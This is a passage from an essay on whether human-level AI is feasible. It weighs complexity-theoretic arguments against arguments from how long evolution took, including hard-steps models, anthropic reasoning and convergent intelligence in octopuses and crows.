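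But the clerk's behaviour also includes writing down the intermediate steps, and a machine that saw those would have a much easier task. The instructions for common hash functions are also public, often as short computer programs. A test that hid both the steps and the instructions would be unfair. In an extreme case, a woman might encrypt messages by combining them with a secret list of random digits that she uses only once. Without the list, no machine or other person could learn to predict the result.

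### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to support a broader pessimism. For example, there are eight strings of three binary digits, so there are $2^8=256$ possible rules that assign "yes" or "no" to each string. Suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for six strings and has to predict the other two. Four rules fit what it has seen, one for each combination of the remaining answers. Whatever the learner predicts, it will get an average of one of the two answers right across those four rules, which is no better than guessing at random.

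In 2017 François Chollet used the no free lunch theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) counters that the actual world is far more orderly than one chosen at random from all possible worlds. Human brains work on the Moon, although natural selection never prepared them for it, because past experience is still a guide to the future there. But they would do badly in a universe where the future bore no simple relation to the past. The blogger segyges similarly argues in *counting arguments and ai* that the theorem would matter in practice only if people chose their problems at random from all possible ones.

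A learner can use this order if it has a suitable inductive bias, which is a built-in tendency that makes it generalise well on some kinds of problem and badly on others. In the three-digit example, a learner biased towards answers that depend only on the first digit will predict both missing answers correctly if that is true. The 2012 ImageNet network was biased towards treating a shape the same way wherever it appeared in a picture, so it did not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

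For any computable rule, some learner has the right bias to learn it, if only because the learner could have the rule built in from the start. But as Guerzhoy accepts, people may never find a bias that makes human-level intelligence easy to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues could therefore argue that finding the bias is the hard part, but this would be a new claim that the Ingenia theorem does not prove.

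### If the task is intractable, where did people come from?

Human children inherit good inductive biases, so a physical process on Earth produced minds that can learn what human adults know. Guerzhoy argues that anyone who believes both that this task is intractable and that minds are physical must accept either that P equals NP or that an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth, perhaps because observers exist only on planets where it happens. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an event.

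An easier response is to doubt that producing a mind is intractable in the relevant sense. An NP-hard problem can have many easy cases, and one success is little evidence of how quickly the required computation grows with the size of the problem. Human beings are a single success, at one size of brain and in one world, but engineers also need only one success.

Dr. Ingenia's task also differs from that of natural selection. She has to match existing human behaviour. Natural selection had no such target before there were humans, and animals with quite different minds could leave descendants too.

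Rich and colleagues, who include van Rooij, warn against using evolution to explain away intractability. Choosing the best action in every situation is intractable in general, so cognitive scientists have proposed that people use methods that need less computation. In one theory, people balance the quality of a decision against the computation needed to reach it. In another, they use a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, and in a third, the mind is divided into many specialised modules. All three theories rely on evolution to produce a design in which these methods work well.

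Rich and colleagues ask how hard it is to find such a design. They describe a world by a set $S$ of situations, a perception function $p$ that turns each situation into what the creature perceives, and a function $m$ that scores the creature's actions from 0 to 1. A cognitive design $C$ is good enough if its average score reaches some minimum $v_{\min}$ and its cost stays within a limit $d_{\max}$:

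$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\,s\big)\ \ge\ v_{\min}\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{cost}(C)\le d_{\max}.$$

They prove that finding a good enough design is NP-hard for all three theories by translating a known NP-hard puzzle into the design problem. In the puzzle, the solver has a collection of three-item sets and must choose some of them so that every item appears exactly once. The result doesn't require a high minimum score, so it covers creatures that do just well enough as well as ones that always choose the best action.

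Evolution could easily produce a creature that considers every combination of actions and situations and picks the best, because a short, fixed program can do that. But the creature would need an astronomical amount of time to make its decisions. There is therefore a tradeoff between how hard a mind is to design and how much computation it needs to think.

The proof assumes that evolution is a random process of mutation, reproduction and selection, and that such a process can't do more than an efficient computer program can. This is reasonable, and remains so if cultural evolution is included. The proof also requires that evolution be able to find a good design reliably in every possible world that fits the description, including worlds whose situations and rewards encode the hardest puzzles a mathematician could devise. This condition is more questionable, because life on Earth had to cope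 with only one world.

Rich and colleagues suggest that our world may be "friendly", meaning that it mostly gives creatures problems they can solve. They admit that this is not yet an explanation, because nobody has specified which features make the world friendly. They also think it more likely that evolution produced minds that can flexibly work out their own strategies than that it worked out all the strategies in advance.

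If Rich and colleagues are right that features of the world made it tractable for minds to arise, those features should help engineers too, because a machine would learn from the same objects, languages and people that human children do. They are right that mentioning evolution isn't enough to explain how thought can be tractable, but their best guess about how minds arose gives some reason to doubt that building one is intractable.

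### Hard in general and hard in particular

Mathematics provides a test of this style of argument. Silicon Reckoner's *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)* sets out an argument that deciding whether a statement has a proof is extremely hard in the general case, so AI will not radically change how hard it is to settle important open questions. The premise about the general case is still true. But in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been an important open question, and said that one of its models had produced the proof and another had formally verified it. The questions mathematicians care about can have structure that makes them much easier than the worst case.

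*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI or people can do, because the theory's results mostly concern fully general solutions to problems of unlimited size. This is too dismissive. *Computational Complexity* observes that AI has already brought most of the practical benefits that people expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain secure. Designers of codes choose problems for which even typical cases seem to be hard. A proof that human behaviour resembles a code in this respect would be a serious obstacle to AGI, but no one, including van Rooij and colleagues, has produced one.

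The claim that current systems are decoys therefore needs support from tests, not from the theorem, and in one respect it already looks too strong. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even Dr. Ingenia's low standard, but a language model given a thousand words of a conversation can choose a plausible next word far more often than random guessing would. That is a large input, since a thousand words take up tens of thousands of bits. A system that did this and guessed at random in every other kind of situation would still beat chance overall, even though it would imitate a person very poorly. This suggests that Dr. Ingenia's standard has little to do with whether a system has human-level intelligence.

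Van Rooij and colleagues are more convincing when they object to the claim that AGI is inevitable. Some people move too quickly from the idea that the mind is a kind of computation to the conclusion that engineers will soon reproduce it. Van Rooij and colleagues quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

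## What evolution's long timescale does and does not show

More people doubt that AGI is feasible because of how long evolution took than because of any theorem. Life on Earth began roughly four billion years ago, and evolution has since produced only one species with general intelligence. AI research has gone on for about seventy years, less than a fifty-millionth as long. On this view, engineers have no good reason to expect success within decades.

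The argument is common and is not usually credited to any one author. Arkady Plotnitsky, a scholar of cultural studies, came close to it in a commentary on Chalmers's work. In Chalmers's summary, evolution may have depended on so much complexity that nobody could reproduce the process artificially in the time available.

A careful sceptic would also point to the immense number of trials evolution ran at once. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have lived on Earth. Intelligence would have been useful to many of them, so if it were easy to produce, it should have appeared earlier and more often. Engineers can plan ahead, but nobody understands intelligence well enough to design it, so they may have to search much as evolution did, with far fewer trials.

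### Time taken and time needed

Something can take much longer to happen than it needs to. A family may live in a house for forty years before adding a second bathroom, even though the plumbing may take only a week.

A neuroscientist writes in Nautilus that all life was single-celled for about three billion years. Sponges, which have no nervous system, first appear in the fossil record about 600 million years ago. The oldest fossils that show a nervous system come from the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. Naro points out in *A Comic Guide to the Evolution of Ancient Cells into Complex Brains* that these nervous systems are too complicated to have been the first. Shulman and Bostrom put the origin of nervous systems at less than a billion years ago, so at least three quarters of the history of life had passed before any animal had one.

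The last stage in the evolution of human intelligence was much shorter. According to Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence*, our ancestors' brains began their fourfold expansion only 2.5 million years ago. That is about 0.06% of the history of life, or 100,000 generations of 25 years each.

Engineers can skip much of the evolution that came before neurons. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply a cell with energy, and Shulman and Bostrom think that molecular evolution may have accounted for a large part of all the selection that ever took place. But some of what brains depend on evolved before the first neuron. One neuroscientist's laboratory found that sponges, which have no neurons, have many of the genes associated with brains. Baum argues that the way genomes are organised, which is older than any brain, also made later evolution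 more productive. An engineer might need a substitute for some of this groundwork.

If the time a step took in evolution measures its difficulty, these dates imply that staying alive, seeing and moving about were the hard part, and that language and mathematics were easy additions at the end. A sceptic could answer that the last step was quick only because our ancestors were lucky. That may be true, but then the time a step took is a poor guide to how hard it was, and the four billion years evolution took are a poor guide to how hard intelligence is to produce.

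Andrew Barron, Marta Halina and Colin Klein have identified five fundamentally different types of brain that arose over about a billion years. *New Publication* (2023), an Australian National University news item about their work, says that there is a long way to go before AI can join the list. That may be true, but we can't infer from the ages of these types how quickly engineers could add a sixth.

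### How quickly an eye can evolve

Biologists have estimated how long at least one complicated organ would take to evolve. In *A pessimistic estimate of the time required for an eye to evolve*, Nilsson and Pelger (1994) described a path from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells, with a protective layer above and a pigment layer below, to a camera-like eye with a lens. The patch sinks to form a cup, the cup's opening narrows, and a lens forms in it. Each small change lets the animal see more detail.

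Nilsson and Pelger divided the path into 1,829 steps, each of which changes some length, width or protein density by 1%. They assumed that selection could shift such a feature by only 0.005% in a generation. The number of generations $n$ then follows from

$$1.00005^{\,n}=1.01^{1829},\qquad n\approx 364{,}000.$$

For small sea animals that breed once a year, this is less than half a million years. Nearly 1,500 such sequences could have taken place one after another since the Cambrian began.

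The estimate may be too low. In *Approximating the Evolution Time of the Eye*, a bachelor's thesis in physics, Rhodes (2007) used genetic algorithms, programs that repeatedly vary a set of candidate designs and keep the better ones. Rhodes concluded that a fixed calculation ignores locally optimal paths and so underestimates the time by at least a factor of five, and probably more. Five times the original figure is 1.8 million generations, still only about a third of 1% of the time since the Cambrian began. *Exploring the Tempo of Eye Evolution through a Web Interface Application* reports that preliminary results from a web tool for varying the assumptions support Nilsson and Pelger, although the model may be limited because it covers only the eye's geometry.

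*The Evolution of Complex Organs* points out that this work is a theoretical model, although people often call it a simulation. No one evolved eyes in a population of digital animals. The model starts with working light-sensitive cells and leaves out the nervous tissue that makes use of the image.

A bigger obstacle to a similar estimate for intelligence is that nobody can measure general intelligence, or lay out a path to it, the way Nilsson and Pelger could for the eye. They measured an eye's quality by how much detail it picks out, and they laid out a path on which every step is an improvement. Their work therefore shows that a complicated organ may need far less time to evolve than the fossil record might suggest, but it gives no figure for the human brain.

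### A slow process with another goal

Natural selection favours traits that help organisms leave descendants, and intelligence is only sometimes one of them. Better brains can use more energy and take longer to mature. In a very dangerous environment, an animal may not live long enough to benefit from what it learns. Shulman and Bostrom also mention the contest between immune systems and parasites, which drives a great deal of selection that does not increase intelligence. The time evolution took is therefore a poor guide to how long it would take to develop intelligence deliberately.

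Selection is slow even when it does favour a trait. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, gives the standard formula for how long a helpful mutation takes to spread through a population of $N$ individuals, if its carriers have on average $1+s$ times as many offspring as the others:

$$\text{generations}\approx\frac{2\ln N}{s}.$$

In a population of $N$, a mutation with advantage $s$ takes about $\ln(N)/s$ generations to become common, and the last non-carriers take about as long again to disappear. In a population of 100,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations in total, or some 19,000 years for humans. The chance that a new mutation of this kind spreads at all is only about $2s$, or 6% in this case. The rest die out by chance while they are still rare.

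Mutations that depend on each other take even longer to spread. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also have mutation A. When only one animal in a hundred has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is about 0.1%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common. A programmer, by contrast, can design a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

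These figures don't add up to a minimum age for the brain, because many mutations can spread through a population at the same time. They do show how much room there is for a faster method. Yudkowsky also points out that if snakes evolve a better venom, foxes gain nothing from it, whereas a programmer can post a useful piece of code online for everyone. (Bacteria do pass genes to other species, so the contrast works better for animals than for life as a whole.)

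Nobody can design a mind quickly, so the careful sceptic's point about planning still needs an answer. Several of Yudkowsky's readers similarly argued that blind variation can be the best method when people don't understand what they want to improve. But engineers also have methods between a finished design and a blind search, such as training a neural network, where each correction goes in a direction that reduces the error. Mutations aren't guided in this way, and it may take an animal's lifetime to find out whether one helped.

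### A forecast of ten million years

In October 1903, 69 days before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, a New York Times editorial applied the timescale argument to aircraft. Samuel Langley's flying machine had just fallen into the Potomac River. *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly* supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It then multiplied both figures by a thousand and suggested that "mathematicians and mechanics" might produce a working machine in one million to ten million years.

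The editorial greatly underestimated how long birds took to evolve, but its forecast was still far too long because it assumed that engineers would be a thousand times slower than evolution.

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, presents a stronger case from a hypothetical, better-informed sceptic of flying machines. The sceptic objects that birds took "billions of generations of billions of individuals" to evolve, and that nobody knows how they soar without flapping or how they steer. The sceptic concludes that engineers may have to evolve flying machines too, by building a large population of them and adjusting the blueprints after each generation of crashes.

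The Wrights worked quite differently. In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright observed that a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had already lifted itself. It had failed because nobody could balance and steer it, and he considered all the other difficulties minor. The brothers had read the reports of earlier experimenters, and in 1902 they made more than 700 flights in one glider, a tiny number of trials by evolution's standards. They needed so few because they knew which problem they were trying to solve.

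Flight is a favourable example for optimists. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, as Skeptic's *The Asteroid That Made a Mouse Into a Man* recounts, whereas human-level intelligence has evolved only once. The Wrights could also tell within seconds whether a glider was stable, while researchers still disagree about how to measure general intelligence. And some of evolution's products have proved much harder to match than wings. Yudkowsky admits, for example, that people can't build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. The aeroplane is a good reason to distrust forecasts based on how long evolution took, but intelligence may still prove much harder to engineer than flight.

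### Whole bodies in a real world

The replies to the sceptic so far have treated evolution as a slow search that engineers can replace with a faster one. A search also needs a way to tell good candidates from bad ones. For evolution, the natural world provided that test. Every animal had to find food, fight off disease, cope with the weather and deal with rivals, all with the same body and brain. As prey became harder to catch, predators faced a harder test that nobody had to design. If engineers run a faster search with a poor test, they will quickly find candidates that pass it but may not be generally intelligent.

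This is the sceptic's best reply, and engineers can't easily get around it by simulating the world. Shulman and Bostrom agree that a simulation accurate down to the smallest physical details would need an infeasible amount of computation. Robots could use the real world instead, but they would have to run in real time, so repeating the important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature would be the best place to develop intelligence. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving directly, whereas natural selection also favored fast reflexes and sharp eyesight. Engineers could also make the tests gradually harder, so that each small improvement is rewarded.

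Engineers also have an advantage that evolution lacked, because they can learn from a general intelligence that already exists. People have written down much of what they learned from living in the world, and a machine trained on those writings doesn't have to rediscover it. How much this helps depends on how much of human competence people have put into words or pictures. They have published far more of what they know about chemistry than of how they move their fingers to tie a shoelace. The sceptic's reply is therefore more persuasive about a machine that must match people in physical work than about one that must match them in cognitive tasks.

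### If blind evolution could do it

Optimists use the same history to argue the opposite. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that the examples of intelligence in nature "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared these examples to the birds, bats and insects that had shown flight to be possible. He also acknowledged that after thirty years of effort, human performance in most areas seemed "as elusive as ever".

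Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010. Evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who do have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Shulman and Bostrom spell out the steps:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. If so, producing it was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
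4. If engineers don't find this extremely difficult, they will probably succeed before too long.
5. Therefore, engineers will build such a machine before long.

Shulman and Bostrom regard the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the fourth. The third depends on optimism about engineers, which needs its own evidence. But someone who is optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve the problem even if it had been extremely difficult for evolution.

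In another version of the argument, engineers don't need to be clever, because they can run artificial evolution on fast computers until it has done as much selection as nature did. Shulman and Bostrom found that a straightforward rerun would need far more computing power than even another century of growth would provide, and they could not say how much shortcuts would reduce that requirement. Chalmers replies to such worries that nobody has to repeat the whole history of life, because any process that resembles it closely enough to produce an intelligent system would be sufficient, even if it takes a very different route.

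Both versions rely on the second premise, that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce. This premise does not follow from the fact that evolution produced intelligence.

### Every evolved species finds that it evolved

A reporter who interviews only lottery winners can't work out the odds of winning from her interviews, because everyone she meets will have won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million. This kind of distortion, caused by how observations reach the observer, is called a selection effect.

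Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities for how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. In both cases, any species that can ask how hard it was will find that evolution produced it. This is an observation selection effect, since there is no one to ask the question on planets where intelligence never evolved.

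The effect also makes the four billion years harder to interpret. Suppose intelligence would take a trillion years to evolve on a typical planet. Few planets, if any, stay habitable that long. If intelligence arose anywhere, it would be on a planet where it evolved improbably early, and its inhabitants would find that it had taken a few billion years. So Earth's four billion years could be far longer than evolution needed, because so much of that time went on other things, or far shorter than evolution would normally need, because Earth was lucky.

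### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact of one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with an example. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. A woman who knows all this wakes up in one of the rooms and can't see or contact anyone else. She then learns she is in room 7. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

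Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), she should reason as if someone had picked her at random from all the observers in her reference class, which is the group she counts herself as belonging to. Here it contains everyone God created. Before she sees her room number, she considers heads and tails equally likely. If the coin landed heads, she was certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was only ten in a thousand. Her probability for heads therefore rises to

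$$\frac{\tfrac12\times1}{\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac{1}{100}}=\frac{100}{101}\approx99\%.$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), her existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Before she sees her room number, she considers tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails creates a hundred times as many people who could be her. The room number then favours heads by a factor of a hundred, and the two adjustments cancel.

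| Probability of heads | Before she sees the room number | After she sees it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Suppose that someone initially considers Hard and Non-hard Intelligence equally likely. Under SSA, with all evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the fact that humans evolved leaves both probabilities at one half, because under either hypothesis every member of the class finds that it evolved.

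Evidence can still change the probabilities if intelligent observers were not bound to find it. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by listening to echoes. If echolocation exists either on 1% of planets with observers like us or on all of them, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the second possibility against the first by 100. The independent evolution of clever animals outside the human line and the timing of major evolutionary changes are also evidence of this kind.

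Under SIA, by contrast, Non-hard Intelligence becomes about $10^{1000}$ times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it implies about $10^{1000}$ times as many planets with observers. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a factor of a trillion trillion ($10^{24}$), Non-hard Intelligence would still be about $10^{976}$ times as likely.

SIA favours hypotheses on which more observers would see what humans see, including a planet about 4.5 billion years old and no sign of aliens. It therefore doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution of intelligence. If intelligence usually appeared within a hundred million years, few observers would find themselves on a planet where it came so late, and if it were common and usually spread between the stars, most observers would see signs of aliens. SIA instead favours an intermediate difficulty, or a universe in which civilisations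 are common but don't travel far. It still gives Hard Intelligence a negligible probability.

Many people will feel that SIA settles a biological question with too little biological evidence. It has other startling consequences. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it. A weakness of SSA is that its answers depend on the choice of reference class. If the woman in room 7 limits her reference class to people who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, her room number doesn't change her probability for heads. Shulman and Bostrom don't choose between the two assumptions. They conclude that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, while SSA, combined with the details of evolutionary history, offers mixed and perhaps moderate support.

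Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to SIA, but he decided that doubts about complexity and selection effects were serious enough to give the evolutionary argument a "secondary role", behind the argument that people could emulate a brain. That is a sensible retreat, because people could study the brain just as well even if evolution had needed extraordinary luck to produce it.

Hard Intelligence also would not prove that engineers must fail, because a design that small inherited changes almost never produce can still be simple to build on purpose. Yudkowsky reports that biologists know of only three cases in which a freely rotating wheel evolved, yet people make wheels easily.

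### What four billion years can support

Sceptics can fairly cite life's four-billion-year history as evidence that breeding intelligence from scratch, in real bodies and with generations of natural length, would take a very long time. But that history doesn't set a minimum for other methods, because an engineer who trains a network or copies a brain doesn't have to wait for cells to evolve or for a gene to spread through a population.

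The same figure is a safe maximum only if a second run of one planet's evolution, on a sufficiently powerful computer, would probably succeed too. If Earth was the one lucky planet in $10^{1000}$, people would have to simulate about that many planets before they could expect another success. We can't tell which case we are in from the age of life on Earth, because anyone able to measure it would be living on a planet where evolution had succeeded.

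## How hard intelligence was to evolve, from fossils and living animals

Two facts help show how hard intelligence was to evolve: how the major innovations are spaced within Earth's habitable period, and whether animals outside the human line also became intelligent. The age of life on Earth is less useful because it can't show whether evolving intelligence was easy or nearly impossible.

### Carter's coincidence

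In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans appeared when the Earth was nearly 5 billion years old, which is about half the Sun's hydrogen-burning life of about 10 billion years. The first timescale depends on mutation and selection and the second on nuclear reactions, so there is no obvious reason for them to be close. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) illustrates how rarely unrelated timescales match. Of about 3,000 known radioactive half-lives, only 38 are within a factor of ten of the Earth's orbital period.

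*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) describes the three possibilities Carter considered. If intelligence typically evolves in much less time than a star lasts, humans should have appeared much earlier in Earth's history. If it typically takes about as long as a star lasts, the similarity between the two timescales is an unlikely coincidence. If it typically takes far longer, most planets never produce intelligence, and the rare exceptions probably produce it late in their star's life. Carter chose the third. He rejected the first partly because he found it "hard to think of any particular reason" why the arrival of humans would have been delayed.

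### Why hard steps come out evenly spaced

Carter supposed that evolution had to pass through one or more hard steps, innovations so unlikely that each would take longer, on average, than a planet stays habitable. Whether a step is hard therefore depends on the time available. Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, compares this to throwing two sixes in a row, which is easy in hundreds of throws but hard in a dozen.

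Suppose a hard step has the same small chance of happening in every million years of a habitable period $T$. On most planets it never happens. On the few where it does, it is about equally likely to have happened at any time. If $n$ such steps must happen in order, their dates on the successful planets behave like $n$ points dropped at random on a line of length $T$ and numbered from left to right. On average the points cut the line into $n+1$ equal pieces, so the spacing between steps and the average date of step $r$ are

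$$\Delta t=\frac{T}{n+1},\qquad \bar t_r=\frac{rT}{n+1}.$$

The formula doesn't depend on the chance of each step, so a step that would normally take 50 billion years leaves the same gaps as one that would take a billion billion years.

Shulman and Bostrom quote an analogy from the economist Robin Hanson, in which someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error and we hear only about successes. The locks would normally take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours. In a typical success they might take 18 seconds, then 5, 15, 17 and 19 minutes. The two easy locks are recognisable from these times, but the three hard ones take about equally long, as would a lock that normally took a million years.

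If Earth's habitable period is 5.6 billion years, of which 4.6 billion have passed, five hard steps would be spaced $5.6/6\approx0.93$ billion years apart on average. Mills and colleagues surveyed the literature and found the five steps that researchers propose most often. The table compares the model's average dates with the evidence from Carter and from Mills and colleagues.

| Proposed hard step | Average date in the model (billion years ago) | Evidence (billion years ago) |
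|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 3.7 | By about 3.7 |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | 2.7 | Before 2.4, perhaps by 3.5 |
| Eukaryotes (cells with a nucleus) | 1.8 | By 1.8 |
| Animals | 0.9 | About 0.6 |
| Humans | About now | Now |

This good fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model allows a great deal of scatter. With five steps, the date of the middle one has a standard deviation of about a billion years, so a much less regular history would also have fitted. Some researchers have also used even spacing to choose the candidates, which makes a good fit less surprising.

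The estimated number of steps depends heavily on how long the Earth will stay habitable. Setting the average date of the last step equal to the present gives a simple rule:

$$n\approx\frac{\text{time used}}{\text{time left}}.$$

Carter originally assumed that about half the time was left, so he estimated one or two steps. By 2007, climate studies had cut the remaining time to about 1 billion years, and he raised his estimate to five, or six if life began on Mars. That estimate may now have to come down, because Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, used three-dimensional climate models and found that photosynthetic life could survive for another 1.8 billion years. The rule then gives $4.6/1.8\approx2.6$ steps.

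None of these estimates allows for a very large number of hard steps. The chance that a successful planet completes all $n$ steps within a fraction $f$ of its habitable period is $f^n$. Shulman and Bostrom report Hanson's calculation that with seven steps and 1.1 billion years left, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With a hundred steps, the figure would be below one in a hundred million. Earth may have been extremely lucky a few times, but ordinary evolution must have been enough between the hard steps.

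### How improbable were the steps?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, chose a set of evolutionary steps and estimated how hard each was, whereas Carter had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated how many there were. Their main candidates were the origin of life, eukaryotes, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

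They began by assuming almost nothing about the expected waiting time for each step. It could be anything from about five minutes, roughly the time a fast-growing bacterium needs to divide, to $10^{19}$ years, with every power of ten equally likely. They then updated these probabilities using the dates of the steps, and corrected for the fact that observers exist only on planets where every step succeeded.

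| Chance that a planet like Earth produces intelligence in time | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | 18% | 0.03% |
| Below 1 in $10^{12}$ | 61% | 98.6% |
| Below 1 in $10^{24}$ | 29% | 89% |

The observable universe has roughly $10^{24}$ stars, so if the last row is right, humans are probably the only intelligent species in it.

The dates are strong evidence against very short waiting times. If a step took a billion years on Earth, its expected waiting time was almost certainly not a few million years. But we can't tell from the dates whether a waiting time was long or absurdly long, for the same reason that Hanson's hard locks look alike. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that the weight given to absurdly long times depends only on their starting assumptions. If they had capped each of the four waiting times at about 16 billion years,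 they would have found a 10% probability that the chance of success is above 10%. They consider such a low cap unreasonable, because some steps may have required a rare combination of many separate changes. The study is therefore good evidence that intelligence doesn't arise quickly and reliably on planets like Earth, but weaker evidence that it is astronomically rare. The result also depends on rejecting the Self-Indication Assumption, which would favour faster steps.

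Intelligent life could be extremely rare for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. Three of the four hard steps came before the first nervous system, in the part of evolution that engineers can mostly skip. The rarity would matter for AGI mainly if any of the hard steps came later, between simple nervous systems and human thought.

### Waiting for oxygen

Mills and colleagues propose a reason for the delay that Carter could not think of. The early Earth had almost no oxygen in its air. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level. According to Mills and colleagues, the atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, so humans could not have lived during the first 91% of the planet's history. Eukaryotes need far less oxygen, but probably still had to wait until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. On this account,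 humans came late because the planet was slow to become suitable, and no step in their evolution had to be improbable.

The other main evidence for hard steps is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give two reasons why an innovation that isn't improbable might still look unique. The first is that other lineages with the same innovation may have died out without leaving a trace. For example, plants and algae owe their chloroplasts to an ancient cell that absorbed a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, but an amoeba called *Paulinella* independently acquired similar structures 90 to 140 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, while land plants have more than 500,000. If *Paulinella* had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the event had happened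 twice.

The second reason is that the first lineage to succeed may stop others from following. It can occupy the available habitats before competitors have time to improve, or it can change the environment so that the innovation can't arise again. For instance, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Carter had already discussed oxygen in 2007. He replied that living things produced it, so its rise may itself have been the result of a hard step. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combines the two views by adding delays to the model. If the planet needs a total time $D$ to change after earlier steps before the next ones can occur, the average date of the last step becomes

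$$\bar t_n=\frac{nT+D}{n+1}.$$

Watson estimates that these delays added up to about 1.5 billion years. With a habitable period of 5.7 billion years, this lowers the best estimate from four hard steps to between two and three. Watson's preferred candidates are oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes and humans.

Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and Watson accepts that their alternative is defensible. Telescope observations may help decide between the two models. If there are no hard steps, planets like Earth should often develop oxygen-rich atmospheres, but Watson expects astronomers to find almost no such atmospheres produced by life.

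The dispute matters for AGI because, if a lack of oxygen held evolution back for billions of years, that delay is not evidence about how hard it is to find a design for an intelligent brain. Engineers would not face the same delay, because their machines don't need oxygen.

Intelligence may still have been hard to evolve once the air was breathable. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species couldn't have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, yet only one is known to have appeared. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version of their model in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen. This shortened the estimated waiting times, but the model still put more than 60% of the probability on planets with less than one chance in $10^{12}$ of producing intelligence.

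### Clever animals outside the human line

Intelligent observers would not necessarily find clever octopuses or echolocation on their planet. There is therefore less reason to suspect that cases of convergent evolution, in which the same ability appears independently in separate lines of descent, reflect only luck on Earth.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which was also an ancestor of earthworms, was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The line leading to crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago, and the line leading to elephants about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that judged elephants comparable to the non-human great apes because of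 their tool use, sense of number, empathy and ability to recognise themselves in a mirror.

In one experiment, researchers put food in a small bucket at the bottom of a vertical tube, out of reach of a crow named Betty. She had a straight piece of wire, which couldn't lift the bucket. Without any training in the task, she bent the wire into a hook and pulled the bucket out. This suggests that she could shape an unfamiliar material to fit a purpose. It's less clear that she worked out the solution from scratch, since wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, and an inherited habit of shaping tools may have helped. Her success shows that a crow brain is capable of this, but most crows might not do the same.

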